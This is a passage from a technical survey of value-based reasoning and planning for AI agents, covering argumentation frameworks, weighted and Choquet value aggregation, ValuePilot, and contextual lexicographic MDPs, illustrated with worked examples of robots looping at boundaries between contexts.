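In the approaches described so far, each audience's ranking of values is fixed in advance. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, consider this unrealistic because, following Searle, they think people usually work out their priorities while reasoning about what to do. To represent this, they use the extended framework from Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), in which an argument can attack an attack.

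A disagreement about the weather illustrates the idea. The BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. Someone says that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the CNN forecast's attack on the BBC's without adding evidence about the weather. Someone else cites statistics showing that CNN is more accurate, which cancels the attack in the other direction. These two remarks contradict each other, so they also attack each other. A further remark, that statistics are a better guide than instinct, cancels the trustworthiness remark's attack on the statistics, and the discussion ends in favour of rain.

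The same method can bring context into Hal's case by adding two ranking arguments, "life before property" and "property before life", which attack each other. The first cancels the rights argument's attack on the necessity argument, and the second cancels the poverty argument's attack on the compensation argument. If there is no further reason to prefer either ranking, there are two defensible positions, which match the two audiences' conclusions.

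Now suppose a flood has cut off Carla's town. Someone argues that in a disaster people must be able to use whatever keeps them alive without worrying about the cost. This argument cancels the attack by "property before life" on "life before property". "Life before property" now wins, the compensation argument is defeated, and Hal owes nothing. In an ordinary week, someone might argue that neighbours can trust one another only if they pay for what they take. This cancels the attack by "life before property" on "property before life", so "property before life" wins and Hal has to pay. The four original arguments and the attacks among them are the same in both cases.

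If people raise both considerations at once, the considerations attack each other in the framework, and people need a further reason to decide between them. For example, someone might point out that the water went down last week, which defeats the flood argument.

A flood can also change the facts. If it makes insulin scarce, Hal's action may actually endanger Carla. That possibility belongs among the arguments about what Hal may do, while the claim that life comes first in a disaster belongs among the arguments about rankings. The framework can therefore represent changed facts and changed priorities separately, but the modeller can't use it to determine which kind of change has happened or to show that life outranks property in a flood. Somebody has to argue for that ranking, and others can dispute it with arguments at a higher level still, though in practice the levels have to end somewhere.

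Modgil and Bench-Capon also use ranking arguments to improve a formal dialogue game. In earlier versions, a player could be forced to commit to a ranking to defend a conclusion that every audience accepts anyway. Their new rules let the player try a ranking and withdraw it. For example, Hal's defender might say that life comes first, and an opponent might reply that property does. The defender then withdraws the claim and says that Hal can compensate Carla. The opponent can't use the poverty argument against this, because that argument fails as an attack when property comes first, so the defender wins without committing to a ranking.

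Courts provide real examples of value rankings that depend on time and place. In *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 New York case, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument for Pierson was that pursuit alone does not give the hunter ownership of a wild animal, a rule that keeps the law clear. An argument for Post was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, a rule that encourages hunting vermin, which is useful. The court put clarity first and decided for Pierson. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a court in another period or jurisdiction may rank the values differently and reach a different result.

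### Preferences from values and knowledge

Value-based argumentation needs a ranking of values before it can reach a conclusion. *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021) derives an agent's preferences from what the agent values and knows, without needing such a ranking.

In this logic, a value is a state of affairs that an agent considers good. It may be as abstract as justice or as concrete as a charged battery. The agent compares only those outcomes that its knowledge doesn't rule out. Outcome *v* is at least as good as outcome *w* exactly when *v* satisfies every one of the agent's values that *w* satisfies, written *S*(*w*) ⊆ *S*(*v*), where *S*(*w*) is the set of the agent's values that *w* satisfies. An ideal outcome satisfies all of the agent's values.

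Suppose Hal has two values: that he survives and that Carla loses nothing. If he takes the insulin and pays, he satisfies both, which is better than taking it without paying or leaving it alone. But if he knows he can't pay, he must choose between taking the insulin, which satisfies only the first value, and leaving it, which satisfies only the second. Neither set of satisfied values contains the other, so the two outcomes can't be compared in this logic, and Hal may choose either.

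Knowledge can change what an agent chooses even when its values stay the same. Lorini gives an example with two robots and an obstacle in front of their charging station. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other. Each also knows that somebody must clear the obstacle before either can charge, and that leaving all the work to the other robot would be exploitation. If a robot can satisfy all its values together, it can rationally choose to help clear the obstacle but not to leave it.

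The logic can also describe an agent that acquires a new value. An outcome that lacks the new value then no longer counts as at least as good as one that has it. This can break a tie between two outcomes, or leave the agent unable to compare two outcomes it could previously rank. It can never make incomparable outcomes comparable, so an agent that cares about more things will often have fewer clear preferences. Lorini suggests counting how many values each outcome satisfies, which would make every pair comparable but treat all values as equally important. He leaves values of differing importance to future work.

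### Value profiles as filters on action

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) instead models an agent that checks whether the consequences of an action are good enough. The agent's value profile sets a minimum level for each value on an ordered scale. The agent rates each possible consequence on the same scale, and a consequence is acceptable only if it reaches the minimum for every value. For example, someone with a high minimum for the taste of coffee will refuse bad cups that someone with a low minimum would drink.

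In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets a minimum of 1 for one value and 2 for another. It rejects a consequence that scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, because exceeding the minimum on one value can't make up for falling short on the other.

The model then applies this test to planning. It describes each action by what must be true or false beforehand and what the action makes true or false. An agent may perform an action only if everything the action makes true is acceptable to the agent. Suppose using the insulin without paying scores 3 for life and 1 for property, while using it and paying scores 3 and 2. If Hal's minimum is 2 for life and 1 for property, he may do either. If he raises the property minimum to 2, he has to pay. If he then has no money, he may not use the insulin at all, however high it scores for life.

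The filter covers only what an agent brings about, so the model permits a plan that leaves an existing unacceptable condition in place. Wyner and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which any action that relies on an unacceptable condition must also remove it. Even this version would not oblige an agent to rescue Hal, since the agent can still do nothing.

Wyner and colleagues see an advantage in minimum levels because more of a value is not always better. One beer may promote happiness, but eight lead to a hangover. Minimum levels also let agents differ without a shared hierarchy of values. But the model doesn't choose between two permitted actions, and it may permit none for an agent with demanding standards. The minimum for each value depends only on the agent, so a person with different standards at home and at work would need two profiles. Wyner and colleagues tested the model in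 a small program that reproduces their own examples, which shows that the rules can run but not that they suit real decisions.

### How much a ranking can settle

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply value-based argumentation to a British debate about speeding. They build arguments from a template: in the present circumstances, someone should perform an action to reach a new situation, achieve a goal and promote a value. They then use seventeen standard questions to generate objections, such as that the action would harm some other value.

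The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Cameras save lives and make motorists obey the limits, but intrude on privacy. Education also saves lives but costs money. This assumes that motorists respond by slowing down, which is uncertain, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the actions of others separately in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*. On this assumption, the ranking of values decides the policy:

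| Ranking, from most to least important | Policy |
|---|---|
| budget, life, freedom, compliance | speed cameras |
| budget, freedom, life, compliance | nothing |
| freedom, life, budget, compliance | education |

The 2021 chapter gives a different ranking for education, with freedom first, then budget, life and compliance. But under the chapter's own rule, this ranking would let the objection about cost defeat the case for education, which can succeed only if life ranks above budget.

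The approach is most useful here because it shows that two people who want different policies may disagree only about whether freedom matters more than life, without requiring a number from either of them. The model also shows when someone changes her mind about the facts instead. For example, if motorists kept speeding, the first ranking would still favour cameras, but only because they would help the budget.

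The same example also shows that a ranking leaves out how much of each value is at stake. Taken literally, ranking budget above life means that any saving, however small, matters more than any number of deaths. Few ministers would say that, though they might well refuse to spend a very large sum to prevent one death. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the budget as a hard constraint, which makes sense when the money isn't available but not when the question is how much to spend. Like the driver's choice between the city and the highway, that question requires numerical weights, not just an ordering.

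The framework also requires a lot of work from the modeller. Bench-Capon assumes that the parties agree on which arguments exist and which attack which. Each argument promotes a single value, although *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the theory to arguments that promote several. People may also dispute whether an argument promotes the value assigned to it, and *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a way to include those disputes in the model.

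Somebody must also supply the orderings. They could be inferred from the arguments a person accepts, and Bench-Capon and other researchers have studied which audiences could accept a given argument. By this reasoning, if Carla agrees with all the attacks in the insulin case and still insists on compensation, she must rank property above life, which seems an unfair description of her. She agrees that Hal was right to save himself with her insulin, and she may only think it reasonable to ask for the price of a dose in return.

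## Value weights that depend on agent and context

Numerical weights can represent a position like Carla's, in which a life matters far more than property but the price of a dose still matters. Weights can also differ between people and between situations. In their 2025 work on contextual value systems, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues express both kinds of variation in one formula.

### The formula

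The formula gives agent *j*'s score for option *e* in context *c*:

*A*ⱼ(*c*, *e*) = *W*ⱼ(*c*) · *G*(*e*)

*G*(*e*) is the list of scores that the grounding gives the option, one for each value. *W*ⱼ(*c*) is the list of weights that the agent gives those values in that context. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. The agent prefers the option with the highest total.

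Suppose route A scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.2 for ecology, while route B scores 0.4 and 0.8. On a business trip, Ana gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 and ecology 0.2, so her total for route A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The table also covers her leisure trips and a second traveller, Omar.

| Traveller and trip | Weights (efficiency, ecology) | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
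| Ana, business | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 | A |
| Ana, leisure | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.68 | B |
| Omar, business | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 | B |

Ana's two trips show context-dependence, and the two business trips show agent-dependence. The routes' scores never change. A traveller takes route A only when their efficiency weight is above about 0.55, so Ana's weight could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 without changing her behaviour.

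Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 1. The first condition means that no agent can oppose a value, and the second means that no agent can be indifferent to all of them. Otherwise, the second condition does not affect choices, since weights of 2 and 1 rank every option in the same order as weights of two-thirds and one-third. But it makes the weights purely relative, so someone who cares intensely about both values can have the same weights as someone who hardly cares about either.

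Rescaling a value changes the result unless its weight changes too. If a modeller halved every ecology score, Omar's totals would become 0.42 for route A and 0.40 for route B, and he would appear to prefer A.

Because the grounding does not depend on context, a modeller has to record rain as a feature of each road. If rain changed only the weights, the driver in the earlier example would never have a reason to leave the motorway, because its dry-day scores are better for speed and equal for safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent groundings to future work.

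### What a weighted sum leaves out

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as "fully compensatory", meaning that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. On business trips, Ana would accept a loss of 0.1 in efficiency for a gain of more than 0.4 in ecology. If scores have no upper limit, as with money saved, a large enough gain can make up for any loss, including a serious loss of safety. If scores run from 0 to 1, some losses may be too large for any possible gain to offset. On Ana's business trips, even an improvement from the worst possible ecology score to the best would make up for a loss of only 0.25 in efficiency. Wyner and colleagues' minimum levels rule out such trade-offs below a threshold, and strict priority orders rule them out altogether.

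A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a third route, C, scores 0.6 for efficiency and 0.5 for ecology. It is greener than A and more efficient than B, so someone who wants a route that is decent on both might well choose it. But no weights make C the top-scoring route. At the break-even point, A and B both score 0.58 and C scores 0.55, and at any other weights either A or B also scores higher than C.

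*ParetoChat* (2026) calls such an option unsupported, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, but no weighted sum selects it. On a graph of efficiency against ecology, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can select only options on the outer, convex edge of the best trade-offs. Letting the weights vary with context may switch Ana between A and B, but the formula will never select C.

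Other rules can select route C, including the one in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), which minimises the largest weighted cost. If we treat each route's shortfall from a perfect score as its cost and give both values a weight of 0.5, the largest weighted costs are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C, so the rule selects C. With suitable weights, this rule can select any of the best trade-offs. A weighted sum may be a poor substitute for someone who wants to limit the worst shortfall, because with two values it can pick a route whose largest weighted cost is nearly twice the lowest possible.

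Non-negative weights also cannot directly represent an agent's opposition to a value. A motorcyclist who enjoys danger may prefer the riskier of two otherwise identical roads, but the formula can at most make her indifferent between them. A modeller could add excitement as a value and ground it in risk, but would need to know about her motive beforehand. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies allow negative importance, so they can represent her preference directly.

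### When values interact

A weighted sum gives the same credit for an improvement in ecology whether a route is fast or slow. This is wrong for someone who sees little value in a green route if it is very slow. A weighted sum can also count the same benefit twice, as when ecology and thrift both reward a car for low fuel use.

*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik, Billhardt et al., 2024) proposes a model that represents interactions between values. It combines scores using the discrete Choquet integral, which uses an importance for every set of values as well as for each value alone.

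Suppose Mira gives efficiency alone an importance of 0.2, ecology alone 0.2, and the two together 1. The lower of a route's two scores is a level that it reaches on both values, so this part counts in full. The amount by which the other score exceeds it counts only at the importance of that value alone:

- Route A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34
- Route B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Route C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52

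Mira takes route C, which no weighted sum could select. If the importances of the two values taken separately added up to 1, the calculation would be an ordinary weighted sum. If they added up to more than 1, the values would overlap, and an option that already served one value would gain less from serving the other.

This flexibility requires much more information. For ten values, a weighted sum has nine numbers to choose freely, while a general Choquet integral has 1,022. Karanik and colleagues reduce this requirement by using Schwartz's theory to determine how values interact. This is a sensible starting point, but the theory mainly describes which values people can easily pursue together. It is less clear whether it also describes how much better an outcome is when it satisfies two such values. The paper illustrates the model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly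 choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. This example shows how the model evaluates decisions, but not whether people combine their values in this way.

### Why weighted sums remain common

Weighted sums are easy to read and convenient for decisions with many steps. If a journey has fifty road segments, its total score is the sum of the segments' scores, so software can evaluate each segment separately. This doesn't work for a rule that scores a journey only by its largest weighted cost, because the whole journey determines which cost is largest.

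In their 2026 article on agents' value systems, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a non-linear rule, such as a neural network, could represent more complex preferences. They worry that nobody could interpret such a rule, so they suggest context-dependent weights as a compromise. Within each context the calculation stays a simple sum, and readable conditions determine when the weights change. For example, a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas.

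*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* used data from 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom made nine choices between two train routes. A single set of weights for time, cost and comfort matched an average of 80.7% of each person's choices, and three sets for three groups of people matched 84.5%. A neural network that did not use these values and treated everyone as one agent reached 96.4%. The paper concludes that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of easily understood values. However, a flexible network can also memorise individual choices, so the gap may overstate how much the weights miss.

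### A few contexts with readable boundaries

The formula allows weights to change with any detail of a situation, including the exact time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think it would be unreasonable for a model to give someone one set of weights at 9:00 and another at 9:01. There may be infinitely many situations, but they assume a person has far fewer value systems. They therefore recommend limiting the number of contexts that change the weights and, if possible, making it easy to see which situations belong to which context.

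They suggest three ways to do this. Clustering would group situations in which a person's priorities are similar and give each group one set of weights. A rule-based method would use explicit conditions, such as "if the trip is for business, use these weights". A meta-heuristic method would search many candidate solutions, keeping and modifying the better ones.

Using fewer contexts doesn't prevent sudden changes, however. If a "working hours" context starts at 9:00, the weights jump at that minute. Gradually changing weights wouldn't prevent sudden changes in behaviour either. If Ana's efficiency weight fell steadily from 0.8 at 9:00 to 0.3 at 17:00, she would still switch from route A to route B at one moment, shortly after 13:00. A better argument for using only a few contexts is that a person can inspect and correct them. Ana can tell her software that a trip is for leisure, but she could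 hardly check a weight that changes slightly every minute.

Trip purpose seems a promising way to separate contexts in which people weigh time and cost differently. The software grouped people in the Swiss data without using trip purpose. About 23% of the group that gave most weight to time were on business trips, compared with 9% of the whole sample. About 16% of the group that gave most weight to cost were on shopping trips, compared with 8% overall.

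These differences are suggestive, but the shopping result involves only about six people in a group of 38. The cost-conscious group also had lower incomes and less access to cars, which could explain its priorities even if shopping had no effect. Each participant had the same trip purpose in all nine choices, so the data show that people on different kinds of trips had different priorities, but not that anyone's priorities changed from one trip to another.

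The contextual formula has not yet been tested in this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed an architecture in which one module calculates the shared grounding from an option's features and another calculates each agent's weights from the context's features. They planned to evaluate it on real route choices. Such a test would need the same people to choose routes on several kinds of trip.

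### ValuePilot: one set of preferences in many scenarios

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that ranks possible actions in household situations by six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A neural network reads a description of the situation and the possible actions, then scores each of them from −1 to 1 on every value. The training data consisted mainly of scenarios and scores generated by GPT-4, then filtered automatically and reviewed by four people.

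The user rates how much each value matters to her, from 0 to 1. Unlike the weights in the contextual formula, these ratings need not add up to 1. The system then ranks the actions in four steps:

1. It pushes the user's ratings towards the extremes, so that 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12.
2. For each action and value, it combines the network's score with a measure of how closely the size of that score matches the user's rating. The network's score counts for 70% of the result and the match for 30%.
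3. It multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how strongly the situation involves the value.
4. It compares the actions in pairs on each value, weights the comparisons by the user's ratings, and ranks each action by how strongly it beats the others on average.

In the second step, if a user gives a value the highest rating, an action that fully serves it gets about 1, but an action that fully violates it gets, oddly, only about −0.4. The violation gets some credit because the match is calculated without regard to whether a score is positive or negative.

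Luo and colleagues tested the system with 40 people, who rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 scenarios. They compared it with several language models, which received the same ratings plus two other participants' ratings and rankings as examples.

| System | Similarity to people's rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.16% | 46.14% |
| GPT-5, the best language model in the test | 69.23% | 38.01% |
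| ValuePilot without the scenario factor | 69.99% | 43.64% |
| ValuePilot without user preferences | 61.07% | 31.82% |

The similarity measure compares the top action in two rankings, then the top two, and so on, and averages the overlap. Random rankings score fairly high on it; with ten actions, for example, they would average 55%. This makes ValuePilot's four-point lead over GPT-5 more meaningful than it first looks. But the lead also depends on how the system combines values. With two of the three alternative methods that Luo and colleagues tried, similarity fell to 67.08% and 68.19%, below GPT-5's score.

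The test probably favours any system that uses people's stated values, because the instructions asked participants to let those values guide their rankings. Luo and colleagues also chose the 70–30 mixture partly because it agreed best with human choices in their experiments. About half the participants were students, and all the scenarios were domestic, so the result may not hold for other people or settings.

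ValuePilot's weights differ between users but not between contexts. Each user has one set of ratings for all 11 scenarios, which fits Luo and colleagues' view that values are stable across situations. The scenario factor has an effect similar to changing the weights, but it ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, so it can increase one value's influence relative to another's by at most 46%. By comparison, Ana's weight on efficiency relative to ecology is more than nine times as high on business trips as on leisure trips.

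The factor also treats users with the same ratings identically, so it can't represent one person who becomes more cautious at work and another who becomes less so. Removing the factor lowered similarity by about three points, which suggests that the situation matters to people's choices. But participants rated the values only for their daily lives in general. Luo and colleagues would have needed new ratings in each scenario to find out whether participants' priorities changed too.

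## Planning when the order of priorities changes from place to place

ValuePilot and the contextual formula both score one decision at a time. A delivery robot makes hundreds of decisions on one trip, and its priorities may change between them, for example when it leaves an empty aisle and enters a corridor where people are working. A plan for the whole trip has to combine decisions made under different priorities, because a robot that makes the right decision for each place may still never reach its destination.

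### Planning with a strict order

Researchers usually model a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model specifies the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy, starts with a provisional value for each state. It then repeatedly recalculates each value from the rewards and the values of the states the agent could reach next, until the values settle. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step's reward counts nine-tenths as much as the previous step's.

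Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) extended this model to several objectives in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Here, an objective is a value expressed as a reward function that a planner can use. They divided the states into regions and gave each region its own lexicographic order, in which a lower objective is used only to choose among actions that tie on every higher one.

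One example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets. When the driver is attentive, the car minimises travel time first and the effort of manual driving second. When she is tired, the order is reversed. Tiredness is part of the state, so the same junction belongs to one region when the driver is attentive and to another when she is tired. On a map of part of Boston, the resulting policy took an attentive driver along a direct route and a tired one along a longer route on which the car could drive itself. The model also treats manual driving as an effort only when the driver is tired, so tiredness changes the effort of driving as well as the order of priorities.

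Wray and colleagues allow some slack, an amount of a higher objective that the agent may give up to do better on a lower one. This keeps the agent from rejecting a road that takes one second longer but saves the driver a great deal of effort. In the driving example, they allowed ten seconds of travel time.

Their algorithm applies the slack at each decision. It finds the best action for the first objective, keeps the actions that come close enough to it, and chooses among those by the second objective. Because small losses at many junctions can add up, the loss allowed at each one is the total slack multiplied by one minus the discount factor. With a total slack of ten seconds and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit at each junction is one second. The algorithm would then reject a road that adds seven seconds, even if the driver lost no time anywhere else. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point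 out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that such local limits rule out too many actions, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

Wray and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can't always reproduce a policy of this kind. In their four-state example, the policy requires a weight of one-third on the first objective in one pair of states and two-thirds in the other pair, so no single set of weights produces it. The proof covers only weights that are the same in every state, so weights that change with context, like Ana's on business and leisure trips, might still work.

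More basically, one number may not be enough because a strict order of priorities violates continuity, an assumption of standard expected utility theory. Continuity means, roughly, that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. But if safety strictly comes first, no chance of arriving sooner can justify even a tiny added risk of a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences in a Markov decision process need a two-part reward for this kind of reason.

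### An order for each context

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a contextual lexicographic Markov decision process, which includes a list of contexts and a strict order of objectives for each. A map assigns every state to one context. The contexts are also ranked, and this ranking is fixed for the whole environment.

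The paper's introductory example is a car that passes through three contexts. Its top priority is travel time on a highway and pedestrian safety in a busy urban area. In a construction zone, its priorities are avoiding uneven surfaces, protecting pedestrians, and speed, in that order. A stretch of broken road in the city could count as both urban and construction, so the map assigns it to whichever context ranks higher.

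Unlike the contextual formula of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this model also lets the reward functions change with the context, so a context can affect both how much an objective matters and how well an action serves it. But the model has no slack, so every order is strict.

### Two good plans that fail together

The difficulty arises at the boundary between two contexts. Suppose a warehouse robot must reach a delivery desk and can be in either of two adjacent cells, P on the left and Q on the right. The desk is two steps left from P, across a wet floor, and four steps right from Q, across a dry one.

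P is in a caution zone, where avoiding slips comes first and fast delivery second. If the whole warehouse were a caution zone, the robot would go right from both cells and take the dry route. Q is in the normal zone, where fast delivery comes first. If the whole warehouse were normal, the robot would go left from both cells, since the wet route takes only three steps even from Q.

Either plan gets the robot to the desk if the robot follows it all the way. But if the robot uses the caution plan at P and the normal plan at Q, it steps right from P to Q, then left from Q to P, and repeats this forever. This happens even though neither zone's priorities are wrong, because the caution plan depends on the robot continuing right after Q, and the normal plan depends on it continuing left after P.

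### Checking and repairing the plan

The algorithm of Rustagi and colleagues first makes a separate plan for each context, as if that context covered every state. It then merges the plans by taking each state's action from the plan for that state's context. This merging creates the loop between P and Q.

Next, the algorithm checks whether the robot can reach the goal from every state by following the merged policy. It gives the goal a reward of 1 and every other state 0, then works out how much of that reward reaches each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell from which the policy leads straight to the desk gets 0.9, a cell one step further back gets 0.81, and so on. P and Q lead only to each other, so both stay at 0. Rustagi and colleagues define a conflict as any state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero, so P and Q are both conflicts.

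The repair starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict. If the caution zone ranks above the normal zone, the algorithm keeps the robot's action at P and recalculates the normal zone's plan with that action fixed. Going left from Q now brings the robot back to Q, so the fastest delivery route is to the right. The robot reaches the desk in four steps from Q and five from P, and never crosses the wet floor.

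If the conflict had remained, the algorithm would have added the next higher-ranked context to the group and recalculated again, from the highest-ranked context down. In the worst case, it revises every context. Computing time grows with the square of the number of contexts and the square of the number of states.

The ranking of contexts thus determines both which context applies to an overlapping state and which context's plan the algorithm revises when two plans conflict. If the normal zone ranked higher, the robot would keep going left from Q, and the algorithm would revise the caution zone's plan instead.

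### What the guarantee requires

Rustagi and colleagues prove that the repair finds a conflict-free policy if one exists under the given ranking of contexts. But the repair can fail when a lower-ranked context gives top priority to something other than arrival.

Suppose Q is in a worker zone, where staying out of people's way comes before delivery, and people are working along the dry route to the right. The worker zone's plan sends the robot left, where there is nobody to disturb, while the caution zone's plan still sends it right from P. When the algorithm recalculates the worker zone's plan, the robot has two options at Q: pass the workers, or go back and forth between P and Q forever. Going back and forth disturbs nobody, so it ranks higher under the strict order. Recalculating the caution zone's plan as well doesn't help, because the new plan still avoids the wet floor. The robot remains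 stuck, although it would arrive if it went right at both cells or left at both.

If the assumption means only that some policy reaches the goal from every state, this example satisfies it and the repair still fails. If it means that planning for the contexts in ranked order will produce such a policy, the guarantee holds but adds little to the assumption.

For problems with a single order of objectives, Miura and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee that an optimal policy reaches the goal. Some policy must reach the goal from every state, and any policy that might never reach it must have infinite cost on the top objective. The second condition fails in the worker zone, where wandering adds no cost on the top objective. A modeller could fix this by adding a large enough cost to every step, but the objective would then measure more than inconvenience to workers.

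Wray and colleagues treat each region as a player in a game and prove that their policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no region could do better by changing only its own plan. This doesn't rule out the problem either, because the stuck robot's policy meets the same condition. To escape the loop, the robot would have to cross the wet floor at P or disturb the workers at Q, and each change would be worse by the order of priorities that applies there.

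### Inferring the contexts from an expert

The planner requires a map that assigns each state to a context. When no map is available, Rustagi and colleagues infer one from an expert's trajectories, which are records of the actions the expert took on the way to the goal. Their method infers only where each set of priorities applies. It assumes that everything else is known, including the possible contexts, their ranking and the order of objectives in each.

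For each state the expert visited, the method compares her action with the action in each context's separate plan. It rules out any context whose plan has a different action or whose reward function doesn't match the rewards recorded there. It then chooses the most probable remaining context, breaking ties in favor of the highest-ranked one.

This works well when the contexts require different actions. If an expert at P steps right, away from the wet floor, she is following the caution plan rather than the normal one. But at a cell where every plan is to step right, her step doesn't show which plan she is following, so the choice between them depends on the ranking unless the rewards differ.

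The method can also misinterpret the actions of an expert who has already dealt with a conflict. In the first warehouse example, an expert at Q has to go right, because going left would only bring her back. The separate plan for the normal zone is to go left, while the caution plan is to go right. Unless the rewards distinguish the two, the method will assign Q to the caution zone. The mistake is harmless there, since the robot goes right either way, but it is the same kind of error as taking a driver's detour in wet weather to mean that she always prioritizes safety.

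For states the expert never visited, the method can use only the reward functions. If those are the same in every context, it assigns the state to the highest-ranked context by default. With few trajectories, the learned map may therefore reflect the ranking of contexts more than the expert's behavior.

### Three simulated domains

Rustagi and colleagues tested the planner on an underwater robot that collects chemical samples, a taxi that can drive itself on some roads, and a warehouse delivery robot. Each domain has three objectives and three contexts. The table lists each context's objectives from most to least important.

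| Domain | Highest-ranked context | Middle context | Lowest-ranked context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | near coral: protect coral, deliver sample, save battery | elsewhere: deliver sample, protect coral, save battery | eddy currents: save battery, deliver sample, protect coral |
| Taxi | self-driving roads: stay on such roads, drop off quickly, comfort | elsewhere: drop off quickly, comfort, self-driving roads | potholes: comfort, drop off quickly, self-driving roads |
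| Warehouse | slippery floor: avoid slips, deliver quickly, avoid workers | elsewhere: deliver quickly, avoid slips, avoid workers | workers in narrow corridors: avoid workers, deliver quickly, avoid slips |

They compared it with six other methods. One considered only the goal. Two applied the highest-ranked context's priorities everywhere, one as a strict order and the other as a weighted sum. The fourth adapted the 2015 lexicographic method to plan for each context in turn, from the highest-ranked down. The fifth was a 2019 neural network that takes the objectives' weights as an input, and the last was their planner without the repair step.

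The table below shows results for the methods that use context, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each domain. Each cell gives the percentage of conflicts, then the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted lexicographic method | 40.4, 39.2 | 34.2, 28.3 | 13.1, 88.7 |
| Neural network with weights | 28.7, 62.4 | 11.2, 94.1 | 4.2, 98.6 |
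| New planner without repair | 19.8, 88.4 | 34.2, 83.0 | 6.7, 95.2 |
| New planner, map given | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| New planner, map learned | 0, 97.2 | 0, 96.4 | 0, 62.8 |

With the correct map, the full planner had no conflicts and always reached the goal, so loops like the one in the worker-zone example evidently did not stop the repair step from working in these domains. The repair step added the last 5 to 17 percentage points to the share of goals reached. Most of the advantage over the adapted lexicographic method comes from planning for each context separately and then merging the plans. In the underwater domain, that alone raised the share of goals reached from 39.2% to 88.4%.

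Rustagi and colleagues also compared the methods by each one's result on its worst objective, and the planner with the correct map did best in every domain. This is an odd test for strict orders, because they don't protect a lower objective when it conflicts with a higher one. A more relevant measure would be how often each method followed the right order in each context.

They then ran the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with five trials per method. On a scale where 1 is best, the planner with the correct map scored 0.90 for avoiding slips and 0.93 for avoiding workers. With the learned map it scored 0.88 and 0.99. Without the repair step, the robot never reached the goal. These results show that the loops are a practical problem and that the planner can run on a physical robot, though five trials per method on one indoor course are little evidence of how reliable it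 would be elsewhere.

### When the map is wrong

The taxi reached its destination in every trial with the correct map but in only 62.8% of trials with the learned one. The planner was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the map. Without the repair step, the taxi still reached its destination in 95.2% of trials with the correct map, so in this domain a wrong map reduced the success rate far more than unrepaired conflicts did. In the other two domains, the learned map reduced the success rate by only three or four points.

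Performance in the taxi domain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.65 percentage points. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small number of trajectories, ten for each version of a domain, and expect more data to help, but they did not test this. The default to the highest-ranked context may also have contributed, since in the taxi domain it would make the car treat unfamiliar streets as places where staying on self-driving roads matters more than dropping off the passenger.

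The learned maps still produced no conflicts, because a conflict exists only when the probability of reaching the goal is exactly zero. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts passes the conflict check. The check also can't detect that the robot is using the wrong priorities, since it tests only whether the robot can reach the goal, so a robot that disturbs every worker on the way to the desk passes too.

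A wrong context does not always change what the agent does. *Contextualize Me* (2022) proves that two contexts either share an optimal policy or have at least one state where the best action differs. The percentage of states that a learned map gets right would therefore be a poor measure of its quality, because a map could be wrong in many states without consequence, or wrong in a single important one and make the taxi drive in circles.

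### Finding out the context before acting

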